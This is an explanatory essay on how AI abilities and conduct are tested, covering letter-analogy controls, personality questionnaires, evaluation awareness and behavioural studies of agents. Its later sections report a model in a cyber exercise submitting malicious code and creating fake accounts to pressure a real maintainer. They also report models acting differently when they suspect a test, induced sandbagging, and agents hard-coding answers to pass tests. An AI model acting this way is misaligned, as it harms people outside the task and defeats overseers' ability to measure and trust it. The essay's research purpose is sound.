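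The pattern of failures is more informative than the totals. When one of the 12 best models failed a question, it usually got the other three in the family right, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. If a model miscounts the objects in one picture but counts them correctly in three similar ones, "it cannot count" is a poor description of the problem. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that something about that question was hard for them.

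### Wrong answers from capable systems

Psychologists, like linguists, distinguish performance on a test from the underlying competence. Mitchell's example is object permanence, which Voudouris and colleagues tested in game-playing networks. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later psychologists think younger babies do know this, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

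How much a wrong answer lowers the odds above depends on how often a system that has the ability would still get the answer wrong. If such a system fails half the time because of some unrelated difficulty, and a system without the ability fails 95% of the time, a wrong answer only roughly halves the odds that the ability is there. The same test can therefore give strong evidence when the answer is right and weak evidence when it is wrong.

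For example, when Beger and colleagues presented the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29%, even with programs for analysing images. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. The gap was wider for Gemini, which got 6% of the grids and 24% of the rules right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could understand the rule and still draw the wrong result. A tester who looked only at the grids would have overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas in the numerical version and underestimated it in the visual one.

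An answer marked wrong sometimes follows a valid rule that the tester didn't intend. Suppose "a d c b e" changes to "a b c d e", and the solver must change "m j k l i" in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives "i j k l m", but swapping the second and fourth letters is also a valid rule, and it gives "m l k j i". Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the errors made by GPT-4 using programs followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study. On problems that involved repairing a sequence, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten, though all ten answers followed a valid rule. Long and colleagues report scores of 3% and 7% for two recent models on the same type of problem. They counted only exact matches as correct, so the scores don't show whether the models failed to find a rule or found a different one.

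Other failures have even less to do with the ability being tested. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time. Counting those refusals as correct, along with a few answers that ran out of space, would raise its score on the strictest measure from 63% to 67%. The models, mostly the smallest ones, also made 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of those errors, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one.

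A model may also give a wrong answer because of how the tester asks, as Hu and Levy found when they compared prompting a model with measuring the probabilities it assigns. Mitchell cites a similar result from Hu and Frank, who tested the grammar of several relatively small models in 2024. They call the extra requirements of a prompt "auxiliary task demands". Large models can often handle these demands, so a prompted test may exaggerate how much more grammar they know than small models.

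### How much help is fair

Researchers comparing models with people also have to decide how to prepare each. The people in Lewis and Mitchell's study saw a simple problem and its solution before they began, while the models saw only the test problem. Stevenson and colleagues tried harder to match the conditions. They left each model's earlier questions and answers in the prompt so that it could learn during the test, as a person might. This generally improved the scores. But they also gave the models a worked example that the people did not get.

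Help can remove an irrelevant obstacle, but it can also do part of the task. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and 67 people played an employee who chose to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. A computer program played the employer and decided whether to inspect. The program adapted to the player's choices, so doing well required some idea of what the employer expected.

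With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far less than people did. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's decision first, it earned 27.8, which did not differ significantly from the human result. The second prompt seems to have brought out a hidden ability, and GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's decisions better than chance.

But the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 points to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than chance. DeepSeek rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. These gains therefore did not come from accurately predicting what the employer would do. In the new version, the prediction was also used to select the best reply to it, so the model had less to work out. A higher score after a change of prompt is not enough to show that the model already had the ability. The tester also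 needs a more direct measure of the ability, such as the accuracy of the predictions here.

The argument over counting is also partly about how to define analogical reasoning. If the term means seeing that two changes are alike, a program that looks up the positions of letters removes an obstacle. If it means applying the change to unfamiliar material without help, the program does part of what the test was meant to measure. More experiments with scrambled alphabets can't settle which definition to use.

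In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) argue that a test provides evidence of language understanding but does not define it, so testers have to state which skill they mean and under what conditions. Otherwise one researcher can present a high score as human-level understanding while another presents a few failures as proof that there is none. They offer a checklist of 16 questions, adapted from the way psychologists and educators justify the use of a test score. Such a checklist could help many testers, since only about half of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

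### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell proposed six principles for such tests in her lecture and published an article on them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Testers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in a machine. They should doubt every explanation, including their own, and design controls to test the alternatives. They should vary the items, try to find out how the system gets its answers, and distinguish performance from competence. They should also study the errors and be willing to publish results that contradict what they hoped to find.

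She considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. She illustrates it with research on babies. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies who had watched a puppet climb a hill preferred a puppet that helped it up over one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it down. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new films had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment and found no significant preference for the helper.

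So a control can have faults of its own, and it took 17 years to get this far. Mitchell is right that such exchanges are less common in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss repetitions of earlier work as lacking novelty. But they do happen, and they can be fast. In the exchange over letter analogies, the claim about GPT-3 appeared in December 2022, the first scrambled alphabet in August 2023 and the reply about counting in April 2024.

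### What a new variant costs

This speed is the best defence of language-based tests. Pfungst needed the horse and a questioner for every trial, but a researcher can correct many faults in a language-based test, such as poor wording or choice of items, by writing more text. Lewis and Mitchell built their main control with one sentence and a list of letters. Webb and colleagues worried about contamination because the scrambled problems were already online, so they made another alphabet and got nearly the same result. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, so the recent models may have been somewhat familiar with it, but the 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

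Generating variants by rule is easy for letters and much harder for ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families of questions. They dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people could answer the original, then another 115 after checking the rest for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. Almost half of the families that people could solve failed this check, even though the researchers had written them carefully. A tester who skipped it would have blamed the models for some of the faults in the questions.

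Researchers also need to test people on the variants. Lewis and Mitchell could call the models brittle only because people's accuracy stayed level on the same problems. Where people's accuracy fell too, as on the harder symbol problems, the models' failure was much weaker evidence of brittleness. For the letter analogies alone, they paid about 260 people $7 each, or roughly $1,800. That is modest for a psychology experiment but many times the cost of sending the same problems to a model, and testing people is easy to leave out.

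## What models say and what they do

Puzzles with scrambled alphabets and coloured grids test what a model can do. Researchers also want to know how a model tends to behave, for example whether it takes risks, gives in to pressure or stays within the limits of a task. The simplest language-based way to find out is to ask the model about itself.

### Personality questionnaires

In the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, people rate how well phrases such as "is talkative" describe them. Psychologists trust the ratings partly because decades of research have linked them to what people do. A researcher can easily paste the same items into a language model's prompt, but to establish construct validity, they would have to show that the model's ratings are also linked to what it does.

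A model produces a rating by predicting the next token of a text, so the rating depends on the whole prompt. If the prompt describes an agreeable assistant, a high rating for agreeableness becomes more probable, just as it would in a story about an agreeable person. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models' survey answers changed with the wording or formatting of the prompt, or differed from the same models' free-form answers. The models' training data may also have included the questionnaires.

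Fine-tuning makes models' questionnaire answers steadier. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. After this training, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied 40% less on the Big Five questionnaire and 45% less on one about self-control. Steady answers might reflect a steady trait or just a consistent self-description, so the researchers compared the answers with behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology.

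| Behaviour | What the model had to do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some carry a penalty | Willingness to turn over more cards |
| Social bias | Match names from two social groups with good or bad attributes | Strength of the preference |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions and rate its confidence twice | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and between the two ratings |
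| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user disagrees | Whether it switched to the user's view |

Research on people predicts how traits should relate to these tasks. For example, more extraverted people tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. If answers and behaviour had been unrelated, about 5% of the links should have passed the usual significance test, so the two were probably related, but not in the way they are in people. The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all links, the direction matched in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

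The researchers also told the models to take on a personality. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction had no measurable effect on how often they gave in to a user.

Two features of the study limit what it can show. Traits predict differences between people, but Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using repeated runs that differed only in the prompt, the randomness setting and chance. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 27 times, their answers might not correlate much with their card-playing either. The tasks were also written prompts, so the study compares two kinds of language-based test. It does show that researchers who want to know whether a model gives in to users should test that instead of asking the model how agreeable it is.

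### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

A more serious mismatch came to light after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted.

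The model had written that the maintainer was part of the exercise. If this had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by going back to the point just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

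With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A prohibition in the summary therefore changed what the model did far more than evidence that the target was real did.

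Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

One possible explanation is that a direct question raises an issue the model would not have raised by itself. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The question then tests whether a model can judge an action when asked about it, and the continued task tests whether that judgement affects what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult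 tasks, but they could not check this without details of the training.

### When a model recognises a test

These experiments were simulations, and the models sometimes noticed, which could make them behave better or worse. Mythos 5 often attacked after reasoning that its targets were simulated and that nobody would get hurt. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replayed incident, but it also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

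The effect on a measured rate is easy to write down. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction q of test scenarios, and that it misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it does not. The tester will observe

r = q·a + (1 − q)·b

If two models misbehave in none of the scenarios they recognise as tests (a = 0%) and in 2% of the others (b = 2%), a model that recognises 20% of the scenarios will misbehave in 1.6% of them overall, and one that recognises 80% will misbehave in only 0.4%. The second model looks four times safer, although both would misbehave at the same rate in situations that neither took for a test.

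To correct for this, a tester would have to know q. Asking the model does not help much because, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the question "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test. They instead examined the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, using a probing classifier built from the difference between the model's states in test contexts and in real use. Given one random prompt of each kind, the classifier scored the test prompt higher about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for prompt length alone. In four existing sets of prompts for testing deception, it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

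Like other results from probing classifiers, these figures do not show that Llama used the information. In another experiment, they instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 51%. Adjusting the internal states in the direction that the classifiers had found recovered less than 5%. The written cue affected the model's behaviour, but the classifiers may not have found the part of the network that responded to it.

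Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a 2026 measurement of a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, indicated that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but did not mention it in writing. A tester who searched only the written reasoning would have missed these cases. The figure comes from one developer's own tests, so it is not a general rate.

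Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2, changing only what the models were told about observation. When they were told that people were monitoring and evaluating the debate, the variety of their vocabulary rose by about 25% from the first round to the last. When they were told of an audience that was not monitoring them, it rose by 17.7%. The difference is modest and concerns only style, so it is weak evidence that monitoring changes what models will do.

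This problem affects both questioning and staged scenarios. A question about honesty or harm reveals what the tester is interested in. A scenario can avoid asking directly, but it has to offer an opportunity to misbehave, and an unusually convenient opportunity is a clue that the model is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that identified other clues, such as terms used only in evaluations, a tool for submitting the answer and unusually formal exchanges. An agent can also look for clues. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent that the institute confined to a closed test environment in April 2026 identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators.

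More realistic scenarios would help, but they cannot show that a model failed to recognise the test. Two recent Claude models refused to help with safety research less often than earlier ones did, but UK AISI said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing in the simulation is real. Some models also say this in real use, as Mythos 5 did about real people in July 2026.

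### The same result by different means

Researchers can study an agent's actions as well as its answers. An agent that repairs a program may read dozens of files and try several changes before it submits anything. These steps leave a record, but a benchmark typically scores only the finished repair.

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that researchers should study agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by watching what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting the results. Their main reason is that equal outcomes can hide different strategies. Two negotiators might win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. The table summarises three examples with software agents.

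| Task | What earns the score | One agent | Another agent | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | The program passes the tests | Writes in special answers for the failing cases | Repairs the underlying fault | Size and structure of the edits |
| Recommend a product | The customer buys it | Picks whatever has high ratings | Works out what the customer wants | Changing the ratings |
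| Settle a complaint | The customer is satisfied | Offers a refund at once | Asks questions and finds a solution | Varying the difficulty of the complaint |

They also put the argument formally. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, and let M(π) be its score. The tester cares about some other property φ(π), such as its strategy. The score cannot identify this property if there are two agents with M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂). A behavioural test adds a measure B, calculated from the record of actions, such that

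φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

The same problem arose with systems L and S, which compared decimals by different rules but both got three pairs out of five right. Their answers to individual pairs served as B. With agents, the tester has a long sequence of actions instead of five answers, but still has to decide which property to look for. The implication also holds in only one direction, because two agents with the same strategy could differ on B, for example if one tends to write longer programs.

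The three examples are imaginary, but Cherep and colleagues also cite real cases. In simulated robot control, a controller that can only switch its motors fully on or off scores as well as ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks, although it could damage a physical robot. The researchers also built a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In a shopping experiment, changes to prices, ratings and other details affected agents' choices far more than they affected human shoppers' choices.

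Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, which explicitly builds on the 2019 proposal to study machines as ethologists study animals. They present observation in context as a complement to research on models' internal workings.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The closest recent work to ethology comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents without a task for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was an instance of Claude Opus 4.7 that could run programs through a coding assistant and keep notes in files. It received the positions and shapes of objects as text and acted through six commands, such as "Jump" and "Throw". Every hour the system reset the island and cleared the agent's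 conversation, but the agent kept its notes.

The researchers replayed the recordings and wrote down what they saw. They then listed the recurring activities, in what ethologists call an ethogram, and had a language model use the list to label the full transcripts. The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. The agents' behavior differed considerably, although they all started from the same state. One made a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive hours and never stepped onto a raised platform.

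These agents wrote down their purposes, which an observer would have to infer if studying an animal. Cloos and colleagues could therefore define an experiment as an episode in which an agent states a hypothesis, tests it and records a discovery. One agent tested whether a block thrown in mid-jump would gain height from the jump by throwing blocks at the same speed from the ground and from the air and comparing how high they went. A recording of its movements alone would not have shown why it was throwing them.

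The agents' descriptions of their own behaviour could also be misleading. One agent recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timing and found that it had been picking the cube up again before the cube had flown anywhere. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The ethogram has a category called "resting", for periods when an agent answered the automatic request to continue with little more than a full stop. The agents often described these periods as deliberate breaks, but their actions show only that they did nothing.

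The study's best evidence comes from an experiment that followed the observation. The researchers gave the 13 agents and 13 newcomers one hour each for several set tasks. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the newcomers. Building more than two required more than the 12 cubes provided, and almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard produced new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this discovery from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three tasks did not change. The notes had evidently affected what the agent could do. False notes could also make an agent perform worse. Another agent had written that it could not reliably stack cubes by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed this false belief.

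Observation also revealed a trick that nobody had thought to test for. Six agents discovered that they could throw in mid-jump, which the simulator's designers had not known was possible. Deleting the trick from one agent's notes increased the time that agent needed to land a block on the highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour meets several traditional criteria for play, such as following self-imposed rules, and leave open whether the agents experienced anything. The behaviour was less spontaneous than the absence of a task suggests, because in the main runs a file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Animals in the wild receive no such description, and these few sentences may have influenced 390 hours of behaviour. Smaller groups of runs used other models or left the file out.

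### Reading everything and doing nothing

Most workplace agents will have something to work on, even if their instructions are vague. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models in four simulated public services, such as a city deciding how to spend a budget and a hospital planning its staffing. Each service was a folder of records containing problems the agent could find and deal with, such as gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. Each model ran 15 times in each service with each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so the researchers could rule out outside events as the cause of an action.

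Three of the prompts, such as "Do what you want," left the choice to the agent. The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. The researchers later added 600 runs with a prompt that resembles a vague request from a manager.

| Prompt | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-ended prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
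| Write a short summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The agents usually read the records but did nothing about them when they had no set task. When given a task, they nearly always produced a file, but half did so without reading the records they were supposed to summarise. A benchmark that checked only whether the file existed would have missed that the records went unread.

With open-ended prompts, Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in about half of all its runs it wrote only generic text unrelated to the records. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote files that agreed with the records in 37% of its runs, more than any other model, and files that contradicted them in 13%. The researchers' university, which was choosing a model for an admissions service at the time, picked Mistral-Small-2603. It was one of the least productive models, but the university chose it because none of the model's files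 in the test contradicted the records or contained only generic text.

The title may be unfair to some of the models. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one, so the researchers had to count these runs as inaction. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026. In the 600 extra runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, though it also contradicted the records in 35%. The agents on the island were far more active than most of these agents, but they ran on a newer model and had notes telling them to be curious, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference mattered.

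### What still depends on language

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, relies even less on instructions than these studies do. In each of its small game-like environments, the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Psychologists test animals in a similar way, and this format makes it harder for a model to rely on a familiar question. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

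The gap between those two scores shows that elicitation still matters when nobody explains the task. Somebody has to write the text that describes what a language model can see and which actions it can take. On the island, that text included the list of commands and the description of a curious character. In the public-service study, replacing one sentence raised the share of productive runs from 19% to 86%.

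Researchers use language again when they interpret the records. Cloos and colleagues used one language model to label activities and another to rate how playful they were. Cherep and colleagues call for more automation of this kind because people read slowly and may notice mainly what they expect. Kozachek and Srivastava used fixed rules for their main results, which make the labels easy to reproduce but cannot distinguish a useful report from a useless one.

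Researchers have therefore returned to observation mostly in combination with language-based testing. They set up the situation with prompts, use the agent's writing to help explain its actions, and have a model sort the transcripts. They also use each method to find experiments for the other. Watching the agents on the island revealed techniques that the researchers could then test by editing notes, and the incident with Mythos 5 led to a controlled comparison of answers and actions. A written question is still the quicker test for many abilities, such as solving analogies in a new alphabet, but a written answer is often a poor substitute for watching the model work when the question is about conduct.

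### Cost, rare events and the labelling model

Observing agents is expensive because they produce so much text. The public-service study alone had 93,594 turns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, reading them with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $736,000 at its public price.

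The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The wider search corrected this, but few organisations outside the large developers have hundreds of millions of transcripts or can afford to search them.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with perfect reading. If an agent does something in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

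1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, researchers have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs and need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. They can reduce the number of runs needed by creating situations in which the behaviour is more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the July incident. But a model may recognise a staged situation as a test.

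A labelling model makes errors too. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary transcript in 1,000, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms in 9.2 million transcripts, and somebody would have to find the four real incidents among them. Labels that call for judgement are less reliable than simple ones. When Kozachek and Srivastava compared a model's ratings with those of seven practitioners, agreement reached their target on seven of nine questions. It fell short on how substantial a file was and on system security, where the practitioners did not agree well with one another either. Researchers who use a fixed list of labels also miss anything not on it, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge about their ethogram.

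The agent's written reasoning can also mislead the labelling model. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it inferred this from a settings file for an AI coding tool, although a human programmer might just as well have used that tool. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a separate incident that Anthropic analysed. The monitor that the company uses to check transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour there, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made it seem justified. A monitor given only the actions would not be misled by the reasoning, but it would also lack the stated hypotheses and goals that made the island transcripts so informative.
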